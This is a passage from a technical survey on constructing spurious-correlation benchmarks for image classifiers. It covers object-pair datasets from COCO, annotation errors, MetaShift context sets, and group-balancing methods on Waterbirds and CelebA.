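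Plumb and colleagues also covered the Spurious object in Both images and counted how often the network's answer changed. How often it changed generally depended more strongly on p in the accepted pairs than in the rejected ones. The accuracy filter therefore seems to detect reliance on the object itself, and not only other differences between the photographs.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a filter of this kind can also distort comparisons within a benchmark. They used COCO to test tools that search for groups of images on which a classifier fails. To create such failures, they mislabeled every training image in a chosen group. Some groups were broad, such as all zebras, and others were narrow, such as elephants with people. They kept a test case only if the network's recall was at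 least 20 points lower inside each chosen group than outside it, and 65 of the 90 cases passed.

The narrow groups were harder to turn into failures, especially when the researchers tried to create several at once. Narrow groups made up 54% of the failures they created in cases with one failure, but only 40% in cases with three. A tool's results on the two kinds of case would therefore differ partly because of the kind of group involved. The researchers solved this by making new cases that varied one factor and held the other constant. The object pairs could have the same problem. If networks ignore the correlation mainly when Main is large and distinctive, for example, the surviving pairs will contain too many small or indistinct objects, and a method's score will mostly reflect its performance on those.

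### Positive and negative correlations

SPIRE tries to balance the four groups by editing training photographs. It removes an object by covering its bounding box with grey, and adds one by pasting in its pixels from another photograph. At p = 0.95, it makes 450 edited copies in each of four ways:

| Starting group | Edit | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Remove Spurious | Just Main |
| Both | Remove Main | Just Spurious |
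| Neither | Add Main | Just Main |
| Neither | Add Spurious | Just Spurious |

Each of the two rare groups grows from 50 images to 950, the same size as the other two groups. Grey boxes and pasted objects are each equally common in images with and without Main, so neither kind of edit is a new cue to the label.

On the eight accepted pairs, SPIRE had the highest balanced accuracy of the six methods when p was at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. Most of the earlier methods also helped when p was at least 0.9. Of these, only feature splitting (FS) helped with negative correlations, and its gain was small. FS assigns half of the network's features to objects in their usual context and half to objects out of it. At p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, no method made much difference, probably because the correlation was too weak for the model to rely on it much.

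At least one method, QCEC ("Quantifying and Controlling the Effects of Context"), fails on negative correlations for a fairly simple reason. It removes one of the two objects from each training image, choosing at random if both are present. When p is low, the rare groups are Both and Neither, and removing objects can create Neither images but never Both images. In an example by Plumb and colleagues with 200 images and p = 0.1, QCEC increases Neither from 10 images to 190 and leaves Both at 10.

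SPIRE can add objects, but when p is low its edits become a cue to the label, because every image with a pasted object contains Main and every image with a grey box lacks it. SPIRE still improved balanced accuracy, perhaps because the original photographs in the training set have no such cue.

QCEC and gradient supervision (GS), which also trains on edited images, were the only earlier methods that substantially reduced the gaps. Both lost balanced accuracy when p was below 0.9, much like the third classifier in the table of invented examples. Plumb and colleagues also tested versions of both methods modified to use grey boxes, as SPIRE does. SPIRE still had the highest balanced accuracy and the smallest recall gap, so its advantage can't be due only to how it removes objects. The modified versions reduced the hallucination gap somewhat more than SPIRE did.

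The results for negative correlations need some caution because Plumb and colleagues chose every method's settings on a single pair, bottles and people, at p = 0.95. Some of the earlier methods might have done better at p = 0.05 with settings chosen for that level. Even on the pair used for tuning, at p = 0.95, SPIRE reached a balanced accuracy of only 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

### How the rarest group limits the dataset

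Suppose a collection has 800 images with both objects, 3,000 with Main only, 40 with Spurious only and 50,000 with neither. The builder sets aside 30 from each group for testing and wants a training set with p = 0.95.

| | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 800 | 3,000 | 40 | 50,000 |
| Left for training | 770 | 2,970 | 10 | 49,970 |
| Required share | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
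| Largest training set this group allows | 1,621 | 118,800 | 400 | 105,200 |

The last row divides the number of images left by the required share. The smallest result limits the training set to 400 images: 190 Both, 10 Just Main, 10 Just Spurious and 190 Neither. That is less than 1% of the collection. Each additional Just Spurious image would allow 40 more training images, until the Both images ran out.

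The limit also depends on p. The same collection allows 800 training images at p = 0.975, but only 40 at p = 0.5 and 21 at p = 0.05. If the builder always used as many images as possible, the training sets with the strongest positive correlation would also be the largest, and it would be hard to separate the effect of correlation from the effect of size. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by using 2,000 images at every level of p. Each of the four groups must then supply 975 training images at one end of the range or the other (assuming that no photograph appears twice in a training set). Probably only a small fraction of COCO's object pairs could meet that requirement.

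The test set and training set draw on the same images, so a larger test set leaves fewer images for training. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 70%, a test with 30 images has a standard error of about 8 points, so the measured accuracy could easily be 60% or 80%. With 100 images the standard error is still almost 5 points, and this collection has fewer than 100 Just Spurious images.

One solution is to divide the collection differently. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues redrew COCO's splits to get 66,874 training, 11,829 validation and 44,584 test images. Another is to add photographs from elsewhere. For their experiments on the whole of COCO, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar used Google Images to bring small test groups up to at least 30 images. The added photographs may differ from COCO's in other ways, such as style or framing, and these differences would mostly affect the rare groups.

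### When "absent" means "not annotated"

The groups Just Main, Just Spurious and Neither all depend on knowing that an object is absent. Whether a missing annotation shows this depends on how the dataset was made:

| Dataset | What annotators checked | What a missing annotation means |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | All 80 categories in every image | The object is probably absent |
| LVIS | Each category in a chosen subset of images | Absent if annotators checked that category, otherwise unknown |
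| Open Images | Labels proposed for each image | Absent if people rejected the label, otherwise unknown |
| Visual Genome | Objects and regions that annotators chose to describe | Unknown |

*LVIS* (2019) introduced a dataset that uses COCO's photographs but has more than a thousand categories. Each category has a positive set of images, in which annotators marked every example, and a negative set, in which they confirmed that there were none. For images outside both sets, the dataset doesn't establish whether the category is present. A benchmark that pairs two categories can therefore use only images checked for both. If annotators had checked each category in an independently chosen 5% of 100,000 images, only about 250 images would have been checked for both.

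*GLIPv2* (2022), a paper on a model that locates objects from text, notes that LVIS categories can also overlap, so that one object belongs to several of them. The two "objects" in a pair might then be a single object with two category names.

COCO is the easiest of the four to use for this purpose, but its annotations have errors too. Eight workers labelled the categories in each image, and according to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a category counted as present at this stage if any of them marked it. This rule reduces missed categories, and later stages were meant to remove false ones.

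Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked how well the result holds up. They re-examined 500 COCO images used in POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture. Each image had at least three annotated objects. POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways, and the error rate depends on which one it uses:

| How POPE chose an object with no annotation | Actually present | Unclear |
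|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| From the most common objects in the dataset | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| From objects that often appear with those in the image | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to a spurious-correlation benchmark, which often pairs objects that appear together. The missed objects included people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. One of the unclear cases was whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

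Even a low rate of annotation errors can badly contaminate a minority group. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of tennis rackets, 990 of them with a person, and annotators miss the person in 1% of those 990. About 10 photographs with people are then grouped with the 10 that have none, so about half of the group without people is mislabeled.

If annotators miss people in some photographs, the group labeled as having no people will contain some, and a network will look less dependent on people than it is. For example, if a network recognizes 87% of rackets with people and 41% of rackets without them, and half the images in the "no people" group actually contain people, its measured recall on that group would be 64%. The recall gap would then be 23 points instead of 46. The effect would be smaller if the annotators missed only tiny or hidden people, because those people might have little effect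 on the network's predictions. Minority groups are small enough for a builder to check by hand, since at p = 0.95 a training set of 2,000 has only 100 minority images.

Annotations marking an object as present were wrong more often. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% were incorrect and another 13.8% unclear. Many errors involved similar or related things, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. When the mislabelled object is Main, these errors can lower accuracy on Both and Just Main, as wrong bird labels can in Waterbirds.

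Studies that count individual objects report many more annotation errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated COCO's 5,000 validation images and found 51,487 objects, 40% more than the original 36,781. Part of the increase comes from objects that COCO had marked together as one area. In a sample of 600 images, expert reviewers found that the original annotations had missed 13.1% of visible objects. But if annotators miss the tenth person in a crowd, the photograph is still correctly labelled as containing a person. The error rates found by Neuhaus and Hein are therefore a better guide to how many photographs end up in the wrong group.

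### Small and hidden objects

An object can be correctly annotated and still be too small or too well hidden for a network to use. The correlation available to the network is then weaker than the group table suggests. Suppose p = 0.95 in a training set of 2,000 images, and the network can't detect Spurious in a fifth of the images that contain it. To the network, the data look like this:

| | Spurious detectable | Spurious not detectable or absent |
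|---|---|---|
| Main present | 760 | 240 |
| Main absent | 40 | 960 |

The phi coefficient falls from 0.90 to about 0.73. Detecting Spurious is still good evidence that Main is present, but failing to detect it is much weaker evidence that Main is absent. Some of the five rejected pairs may have had this problem, although Plumb and colleagues don't report object sizes.

A builder can use the bounding boxes to require a minimum object size. Images in which the object is present but too small should be left out, because counting the object as "absent" would put them in the wrong group. The minimum makes the supply problem worse, since it removes images from Both and Just Spurious, but it also reduces the problem of missing annotations if the builder can rule out large objects that nobody annotated. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators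 largely agreed, the number missing from COCO's validation annotations fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

### What else changes with the chosen object

As with the dogs on sofas, photographs with and without Spurious can differ in other ways. A racket without a person, for example, is more likely to be lying on a table or filling the picture. A network that does worse on such images for that reason would show the same recall gap as one that relied on the person.

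Plumb and colleagues recognize this problem, which is partly why SPIRE looks for shortcuts by editing photographs. If a network stops detecting a racket when the person is covered with a grey box, the racket's size and setting can't be the explanation, because they haven't changed. The box itself could be, since photographs rarely contain one. Unedited photographs avoid that problem, so the two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than either alone.

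Balancing the test set doesn't remove the other differences either, because it balances only the annotated attribute. If Main is a tennis racket, most images with a racket will show a tennis court, whether or not a person is present, and most images without a racket won't. A network that detects courts could therefore have high balanced accuracy and small gaps without recognizing rackets. Its score would correctly show that it doesn't rely on people, but not that it has learned what a racket looks like.

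A builder can check for some of these differences with the annotations used to select the images. If the attribute is a dining table, the groups with tables will probably also contain more chairs and forks. The builder can see this by comparing how often each of COCO's other 78 categories appears in the four groups. The builder could then match the groups on the most unequal categories or on the size of Main, although each added condition leaves fewer usable images. COCO has no categories for courts, lighting or camera angle, so checking for those differences requires other information.

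### Generating test cases automatically

Once a builder has annotations, a program can produce a large number of benchmarks by choosing different labels, attributes and correlation strengths. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, did this to test tools that search for a model's failing groups. Their images came from CelebA, ImageNet and a collection of chest X-rays instead of COCO, and they also used recordings of brain activity. The procedure for correlations was as follows:

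1. Choose a label and another annotated variable, both with yes-or-no values.
2. Discard images until the phi coefficient between the two reaches a chosen value between 0.2 and 0.8.
3. Train a model on the remaining images.
4. Keep the case only if the model's accuracy is at least 10 points lower on images where the label and the variable disagree.
5. Give the model and the labelled images to the search tool, without the second variable, and check whether it finds the images where the two disagree.

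To work out how many images to keep, let n be the size of the new dataset, and let a and b be the shares of images with the label and with the other variable. The number that should have both is approximately

n₁₁ = n[ab + α √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))]

where α is the chosen correlation. The other three counts follow by subtraction. With 2,000 images, a = b = 0.5 and α = 0.8, this gives 900 images with both, 100 with each one alone and 900 with neither. These are the counts that Plumb and colleagues would get at p = 0.9. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to p = 0.6. For evenly split variables, the range in *Domino* is therefore narrower than in the COCO benchmark, and it includes no negative correlations.

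In this step, the appendix of *Domino* mistakenly gives the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable as a(1 − a), which is the variance, leaving out the square root. In the same example, the printed formula would give only 600 images with both, and a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.8. Anyone who reimplements the procedure should check the correlation in the resulting dataset.

Some target values of φ also can't be reached with the original shares of the two variables. In CelebA, those shares limit φ to at most 0.36. To reach a higher target, the program has to change the shares as well, for example by discarding most of the dark-haired faces.

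Eyuboglu and colleagues produced 1,235 cases with trained models. Of these cases, 706 involved correlations, and the others involved rare groups or groups with many wrong labels. Their search tool, Domino, accurately identified the failing group in 36% of all cases.

On the correlation cases with natural images, however, a much simpler method, which sorted images only by their true label and the model's prediction, did better than Domino's procedure for grouping images. This works because a model that relies on the second variable makes most of its mistakes on images where that variable disagrees with the label, so the misclassified images are already close to the group the tool is supposed to find. A tool can therefore score well on these cases without identifying what the images have in common.

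Scoring is also difficult because a trained model may have other weaknesses the builder doesn't know about, and a tool that finds one of these is marked wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added cases with simulated models, whose errors outside the chosen group are random.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues raise a different objection, that such cases usually contain only one failure, while real models often have several. In their tests, the search tools generally found a smaller share of the failures when there were more of them. In their main set of COCO cases, which had one to three failures each, Domino found 38% of the failures on average, and the best tool, their own PlaneSpot, found 48%.

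## Selecting photographs by their annotated context

Plumb and colleagues used one object as the attribute in each of their COCO benchmarks, and only 13 pairs of objects had enough photographs in every group. A builder can get many more comparisons by sorting each class's photographs by context, which may be another object, a place, the weather or a property such as colour. Liang and Zou (2022) did this with Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with detailed annotations. Their dataset, MetaShift, has 12,868 sets of images from 410 classes, each named for its class and context, such as cat(sink) or dog(frisbee).

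### From tags to sets of images

Liang and Zou started from a cleaned version of Visual Genome with 113,018 images. For each class, such as cats, they collected every image that contains it. They made a candidate set for each tag that appears in these images, such as all cats with a sink, and discarded sets with fewer than about 25 images. The tags cover 1,702 kinds of object, 37 general contexts (such as indoor, rainy or bathroom) and 114 attributes (such as red, plastic or round).

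An average class has 31 sets, and an average set has 200 images. Together the sets have about 2.6 million entries, or 23 for every photograph in the collection. The sets overlap because a photograph of a dog with grass and a frisbee belongs to both dog(grass) and dog(frisbee). Anyone who trains on one of these sets and tests on the other must first remove the shared images from the training data. The number of sets depends on the release. MetaShift's *Getting Started* page lists 13,543 sets with more than 25 images, 675 more than the paper.

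A set such as dog(bench) requires only that a bench is present, so Visual Genome's incomplete annotations do less harm than in a design that also needs images without benches. Some of the dogs may still be near other objects that nobody tagged.

### How far apart two contexts are

Some contexts are almost the same, because most photographs of a faucet also show a sink. Liang and Zou measure this with the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of images two sets share by the size of the smaller set:

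overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

Suppose there are 40 images of cats with faucets, 120 of cats with sinks and 80 of cats with cabinets:

| Pair of contexts | Shared images | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Faucet and sink | 30 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Sink and cabinet | 20 | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| Faucet and cabinet | 3 | 3/40 = 0.075 |

Dividing by the size of the smaller set gives a high overlap when a narrow context falls mostly inside a broad one. For faucets and sinks, dividing by the 130 images that appear in at least one of the two sets would give only 0.23.

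The overlaps form a graph for each class, in which every context is a node and every overlap is the weight of a connection. Liang and Zou remove connections below 0.1, so the faucet and the cabinet lose theirs. The two are still related through the sink, and a method called spectral embedding takes this into account. It gives each context i a position xᵢ in space and, as Liang and Zou write it, chooses the positions that minimize

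Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², subject to Xᵀ1 = 0 and XᵀX = I

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between contexts i and j, and the rows of X are the positions. A large weight penalizes placing two contexts far apart. The first constraint centres the positions on zero, and the second prevents the trivial solution of putting every context at the same point. The coordinates are the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − A, with the smallest eigenvalues, leaving out the first, which has the same value at every node. D is a diagonal matrix containing the total weight of each node's connections.

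With one coordinate, the example places the faucet at about 0.52, the sink at 0.29 and the cabinet at −0.81. The distance is then 0.2 between faucet and sink, 1.1 between sink and cabinet, and 1.3 between faucet and cabinet. The faucet and cabinet get a distance even though they are not directly connected.

These distances are based on tags, not pixels, so two contexts that look alike can be far apart if they rarely share a photograph. The distances are also relative to the other contexts of the same class, because the second constraint fixes the overall spread of the positions in each graph. A distance of 1.4 between two dog contexts need not mean the same as 1.4 between two truck contexts.

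### Testing on dogs with shelves

Liang and Zou used the distances to set up a series of increasingly difficult tests. In the first task, a network had to tell cats from dogs after training on 400 images. The cats were always with sofas or beds. The dogs came from one of four pairs of contexts, and the test consisted of 129 images of dogs with shelves. Liang and Zou also repeated the experiment with eight more kinds of animal as possible answers. With ordinary training of a ResNet-18, accuracy on the test dogs was as follows:

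| Context of the training dogs | Distance from shelves | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet or bed | 0.44 | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| Bag or box | 0.71 | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Bench or bike | 1.12 | 35.7% | 44.8% |
| Boat or surfboard | 1.43 | 24.0% | 26.5% |

In the last row, the two-class network scored 24%, labeling about three quarters of the dogs as cats. Tossing a coin would score about 50%. On a balanced test of cats and dogs, any classifier that ignores the image also scores about 50%, but on a test with only dogs it can score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how often it answers "dog". The 24% therefore shows a strong tendency to answer "cat" for these images, but doesn't by itself show why.

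The comparison between the rows is more informative because only the training dogs changed, while the training cats, the test dogs and the number of training images stayed the same. A likely explanation is that the network learned to associate rooms with cats. If its training dogs were all on boats or surfboards, a dog beside a shelf has surroundings much more like those of the training cats than those of the training dogs.

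Adding photographs of cats with shelves to the test would help check this. A network that relied on the room should get nearly all of those cats right while failing on the dogs. A network that also got many of the cats wrong would have trouble with shelves in general, or with telling the animals apart.

The training correlation between context and class also gets stronger across the series, which may partly explain why accuracy falls. In the first row, beds appear with both cats and dogs, so a bed is weak evidence for either label. In the last row, the two classes share no contexts, and the network can separate them by background alone. The distance from shelves doesn't measure this change because it compares only dog contexts.

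Three other tasks followed the same design, each with a test on one class in one context. The entries give the distance and then the accuracy of ordinary training:

| Test images | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 trucks with airplanes (trucks or buses) | 0.81: 95.0% | 1.20: 86.3% | 1.42: 70.2% | 1.52: 60.9% |
| 140 horses with barns (horses or elephants) | 0.44: 96.4% | 0.63: 82.1% | 0.89: 79.3% | 1.44: 72.9% |
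| 375 cups with coffee (cups or bowls) | 0.16: 88.8% | 0.47: 76.8% | 1.03: 40.1% | 1.31: 27.6% |

Accuracy fell with distance in every task, so the measure orders contexts sensibly within a class. It is less reliable for comparing classes. At a distance of about 1.4, accuracy was 24% for dogs but 70% for trucks and 73% for horses. Horses and elephants are probably easier to tell apart by shape than cats and dogs, so a classifier would rely less on the background.

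Liang and Zou compared ordinary training with four mitigation methods. Ordinary training did best at the shortest distance in all four tasks. At the longest distance, at least one mitigation method beat it in every task, by 5 to 13 points. IRM, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every context, did best on dogs and cups. Group DRO did best on trucks, and CDANN, which trains the network to hide differences between contexts, did best on horses. With 129 test dogs, an accuracy near 24% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the smaller differences between methods could be noise.

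### Contexts that are rare and contexts that are absent

The shelf test uses a context absent from training, since neither class appears with a shelf. In Waterbirds, the difficult contexts appear in training but are rare. Liang and Zou call the first setting domain generalization and the second subpopulation shift. Reweighting can't help when contexts are absent, as in the many-to-many version of *Spawrious*, so a mitigation method has to create the missing images or find features that carry over to new contexts.

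For the rare setting, Liang and Zou used cats and dogs again, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the attribute. In the training set, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs together made up 12%, 6% or 1% of its 1,700 images. The test set had 576 images, divided equally among the four groups.

| Minority share | Minority images (approximate) | Average accuracy | Worst group | Best worst-group result of the other methods |
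|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 204 | 84.0% | 71.5% | 75.0% (CDANN) |
| 6% | 102 | 82.3% | 70.1% | 71.5% (IRM and group DRO) |
| 1% | 17 | 75.9% | 56.2% | 62.5% (CDANN) |

The first two accuracy columns are for ordinary training. Halving the minority images from 204 to 102 barely changed accuracy on the worst group, but cutting them to 17 lowered it by 14 points. In the ten-class version, the last reduction had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 63.8% to 33.9%.

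Liang and Zou conclude that the mitigation methods typically beat ordinary training on the worst group, but their two-class results support this only weakly. They compared four methods with ordinary training at three minority shares. In these 12 comparisons, the mitigation method did better in seven, worse in four and equally well in one. Each test group has 144 images, so the 1.4-point lead at a minority share of 6% is a difference of two photographs.

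The baseline also differs slightly from ordinary training. Liang and Zou used DomainBed, a shared code library for comparing such methods, and they note that its version of ordinary training shows the network images from smaller domains more often than their share of the data. If that helped the minority groups here, training without it would have done worse, and the other methods' advantage would look larger.

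Wrong context tags could also make the smallest minority share inaccurate. If 1% of the 1,683 majority images had the wrong tag, the training set would contain about 17 extra minority images, doubling the intended number. Liang and Zou argue that such noise makes the task more realistic, since few people would collect a dog dataset that is 100% indoors. That is reasonable for a general test of robustness, but less helpful for measuring how accuracy changes between correlation levels of 99% and 98%.

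A context left out of training can still be easy. In another experiment, Liang and Zou trained a network on 26 sets of cats and dogs, with 50 images from each. When they left out cat(faucet) and dog(frisbee) and used them only for testing, accuracy was 98.1% and 96.6%. They suggest that these sets are easy. The backgrounds probably also help, because a faucet suggests a room and a frisbee suggests a park, and each setting points to the right animal. An absent context is a good test for shortcuts only if the shortcut would give the wrong answer there.

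The same experiment provides some evidence on which training images discourage shortcuts. After every training step, Liang and Zou measured how the loss changed on each set of validation images, and used a linear regression to attribute the change to the sets in that step's batch. Training on indoor cats tended to make the network worse on indoor dogs, and vice versa. Yet indoor sets such as dog(sheet) improved the network most on dog(animal), a set of mostly outdoor photographs absent from training. Liang and Zou suggest that the conflict between indoor cats and indoor dogs pushes the network towards features that work both indoors and outdoors. This fits the idea that photographs which break the usual pairing of class and setting are especially useful, although the regression doesn't show what features the network learned.

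### Several benchmarks with one name

MetaShift is a tool for making benchmarks, and papers that report a "MetaShift" score don't all use the same one. The main cat and dog versions are:

| Version | Training cats | Training dogs | Test images | Difficult context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shelf test | Sofa, bed | One of four pairs | Dogs with shelves | Absent |
| Indoor/outdoor, mixed | Mostly indoor | Mostly outdoor | All four groups equally | Rare |
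| Indoor/outdoor, unmixed | Indoor only | Outdoor only | Outdoor cats, indoor dogs | Absent |
| Two-class shelf test | Sofa, bed | Bench, bike | Cats and dogs with shelves | Absent |

The program that comes with MetaShift produces both indoor/outdoor versions, and the user can set the number of minority images in the mixed one. Two papers can therefore use the mixed version with different correlation levels. Yang and colleagues use an indoor/outdoor version in their comparison of 20 training methods.

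Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, used the two-class shelf test to evaluate a mitigation method called DISC. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, a paper on a method that generates extra training images, state that they follow the same setup. Their training counts are different:

| Images | *Discover and Cure* | *SAGE* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: cat, sofa | 231 | 202 | 29 |
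| Training: cat, bed | 380 | 348 | 32 |
| Training: dog, bench | 145 | 124 | 21 |
| Training: dog, bike | 367 | 350 | 17 |
| Training: total | 1,123 | 1,024 | 99 |
| Validation: cat / dog, shelf | 34 / 47 | 34 / 47 | 0 |
| Test: cat / dog, shelf | 201 / 259 | 201 / 259 | 0 |

*SAGE* has about 9% fewer training images, with fewer in each of the four groups. Luo and colleagues don't explain why. They may have removed photographs that belong to more than one set, such as one of a cat in a room with both a sofa and a bed. The two papers agree on every group count for Waterbirds, so the discrepancy is specific to MetaShift.

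The effect on the results is probably modest, but it can't be ruled out. With ordinary training, Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 72.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.1%, while Luo and colleagues report 77.4% and 64.2%. Differences in training could also explain these gaps. Luo and colleagues compare their method's worst-group accuracy of 79.1% with the published 73.5% for DISC, which was trained on the larger set. Testing that 5.6-point lead fairly would require training both methods on the same images.

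"Worst group" also has a narrower meaning here than in Waterbirds. The test has only two groups, cats with shelves and dogs with shelves, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two class accuracies. The test has no images of cats with sofas to compare with the cats with shelves. A more direct test of this shortcut would use dogs on sofas, because sofas are the usual context for cats in the training set. The program for the original shelf test already produces a folder of these images.

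Wu and colleagues tested the same methods on MetaShift and Waterbirds, and the worst-group results show how differently the methods can behave in the two settings:

| Method | MetaShift (absent context) | Waterbirds (rare context) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| Giving minority groups more weight | 60.5% | 76.2% |
| JTT | 64.6% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | 66.0% | 90.6% |
| DISC | 73.5% | 88.7% |

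Group DRO gained 27 points on Waterbirds but only 4 on MetaShift, where ordinary training varied by almost 5 points between runs. The missing contexts plausibly explain the smaller gain. Group DRO can give more weight to the dogs on benches, the smallest training group, but those dogs follow the usual pairing as much as the dogs with bikes do.

DISC instead changes the training images. It uses generated pictures of 224 concepts, such as "bed" and "curtain", to estimate which concepts the network links to a class inconsistently across parts of the training data. It then blends pictures of those concepts into images of the other class, which creates combinations that the training set lacks, such as a dog with a bed. The two datasets also differ in size and in how their images were made, so the table doesn't prove that the missing contexts are the cause.

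Some methods also train on the validation images, which changes the setting. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains a network's last layer on validation data with equal numbers from each group. Luo and colleagues used 68 validation photographs of cats and dogs with shelves for this, so the network had seen the test context before the test. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.5% with these photographs. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with generated images based on the sofa, bed, bench and bike photographs, it reached 62.6% to 73.4%, depending on how many images they generated. Validation groups this small make any such comparison imprecise.

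### Other collections sorted by context

Visual Genome's annotators described photographs that already existed. For NICO, an earlier dataset, the contexts were chosen first, and images were found by searching the web for phrases that combined an object with a context. This lets a builder look for an unusual combination instead of hoping that an existing collection contains it. Liang and Zou count 190 sets of images in NICO, in 19 classes, far fewer than in MetaShift.

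All classes in NICO++, a larger successor, share contexts such as grass, rock and water. It therefore suits tests with absent contexts, in which a model trains on some contexts and has to classify the same objects in others. A resampled version tests rare contexts instead. It merges the classes into superclasses, such as mammals and birds, and selects the training images so that 95% of those in each superclass show one context.

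Suppose there are six superclasses and six contexts, and each superclass has 1,900 training images (95%) in its usual context and 20 in each of the other five. Then 30 of the 36 groups are minority groups, and knowing the context removes about 84% of the uncertainty about the superclass, compared with 71% for two classes at the same correlation level. A superclass also covers several kinds of animal or object. The 20 mammals in a rare context might include no horses, so a network could fail on horses there even if its training images included other mammals in that context.

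MetaCoCo (Meta Concept Context) applies the idea to few-shot learning, where a model trains on many classes and then has to recognize new ones from a handful of labelled examples, sometimes only one per class. Each photograph in MetaCoCo has a concept, which is its label, and a context. The benchmark tests whether models still recognize new classes when the links between concept and context from training no longer hold.

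Few-shot learning is especially prone to this problem because a small sample can contain a perfect correlation by chance. Suppose that cats and dogs are each equally likely to be indoors or outdoors. With one example of each animal, there is a 50% chance that one is indoors and the other outdoors, so a model could tell the two examples apart by background alone. With five examples of each, the chance that all the cats are in one setting and all the dogs in the other is only 1 in 512.

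## Choosing group proportions for training, validation and test data

A benchmark builder has to choose the mix of groups three times. The training mix controls how useful the attribute is to a network. The validation mix influences which settings and stopping point researchers pick, and the test mix limits how precisely they can measure accuracy on each group. The three mixes don't have to match. In Waterbirds, only the training set has the 95% correlation level:

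| Waterbirds | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
| Validation | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 | 1,199 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

The validation and test sets are balanced only by background, and landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to 1 in both.

CelebA keeps its natural proportions in every split, because Sagawa and colleagues used the official division of the photographs. These are the training counts:

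| CelebA, training | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 (14.1%) | 1,387 (0.9%) | 24,267 |
| Dark-haired | 71,629 (44.0%) | 66,874 (41.1%) | 138,503 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Blond men are rare in CelebA's test set too. The standard deviations that Sagawa and colleagues publish imply that it has only about 180.

A third design uses the training proportions for validation and balances only the test set. One example is SpuCo Dogs, where the label is a dog's size and the attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,000 training images and 500 validation images for each majority group, and 500 training images and 25 validation images for each minority group. Each of the four groups has 500 test images.

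### Rare classes and rare combinations

A group can be rare because its class is rare, because its attribute is unusual for that class, or for both reasons. The odds in the Waterbirds training set separate the two effects. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 overall, and seeing the background changes those odds by a factor of 19:

| Background | Landbirds per waterbird, overall | Effect of the background | Landbirds per waterbird, on this background |
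|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3.3 | × 19 | 62 |
| Water | 3.3 | ÷ 19 | 0.17 |

Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water each make up 5% of their class, but there are more landbirds than waterbirds overall. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the class sizes therefore favor the wrong label, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds 62 to 1 on that background. For a landbird on water, the class sizes favor the correct label, which reduces the odds against it to about 6 to 1. This helps explain why waterbirds on land are so often the group with the lowest accuracy.

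The class sizes matter even more in CelebA. Dark hair is more common than blond hair by 3.1 to 1 among women and 48 to 1 among men. A classifier given only the person's gender therefore can't do better than always answering "dark", which is right 85% of the time. Answering "blond" for women and "dark" for men would be right only 55% of the time. Gender can still affect the prediction when the hair colour is unclear, but unlike the background in Waterbirds, it isn't a shortcut that works by itself.

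Balancing the classes makes gender more useful for predicting hair colour. If blond and dark-haired people were equally common and the share of women in each class stayed the same, guessing from gender alone would be right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Yet Yang and colleagues found that balancing only the hair colours raised worst-group accuracy by more than 16 points. The benefit of training on a larger share of blond people evidently outweighed the effect of making gender a more useful cue.

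### How far simple balancing goes

A researcher who has group labels can remove both kinds of imbalance by making all groups count equally in training. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 training images in Waterbirds (4.7%) and 5,548 in CelebA (3.4%). Upweighting keeps every image but gives those in small groups larger weights in the loss or draws them more often.

Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, found that such simple methods rival more complex ones. The published comparisons between upweighting and group DRO mostly agree. These are worst-group accuracies:

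| Benchmark | Source | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | Liu and colleagues | 64.9% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| *Spawrious*, one-to-one easy | Liu and colleagues | 78.4% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
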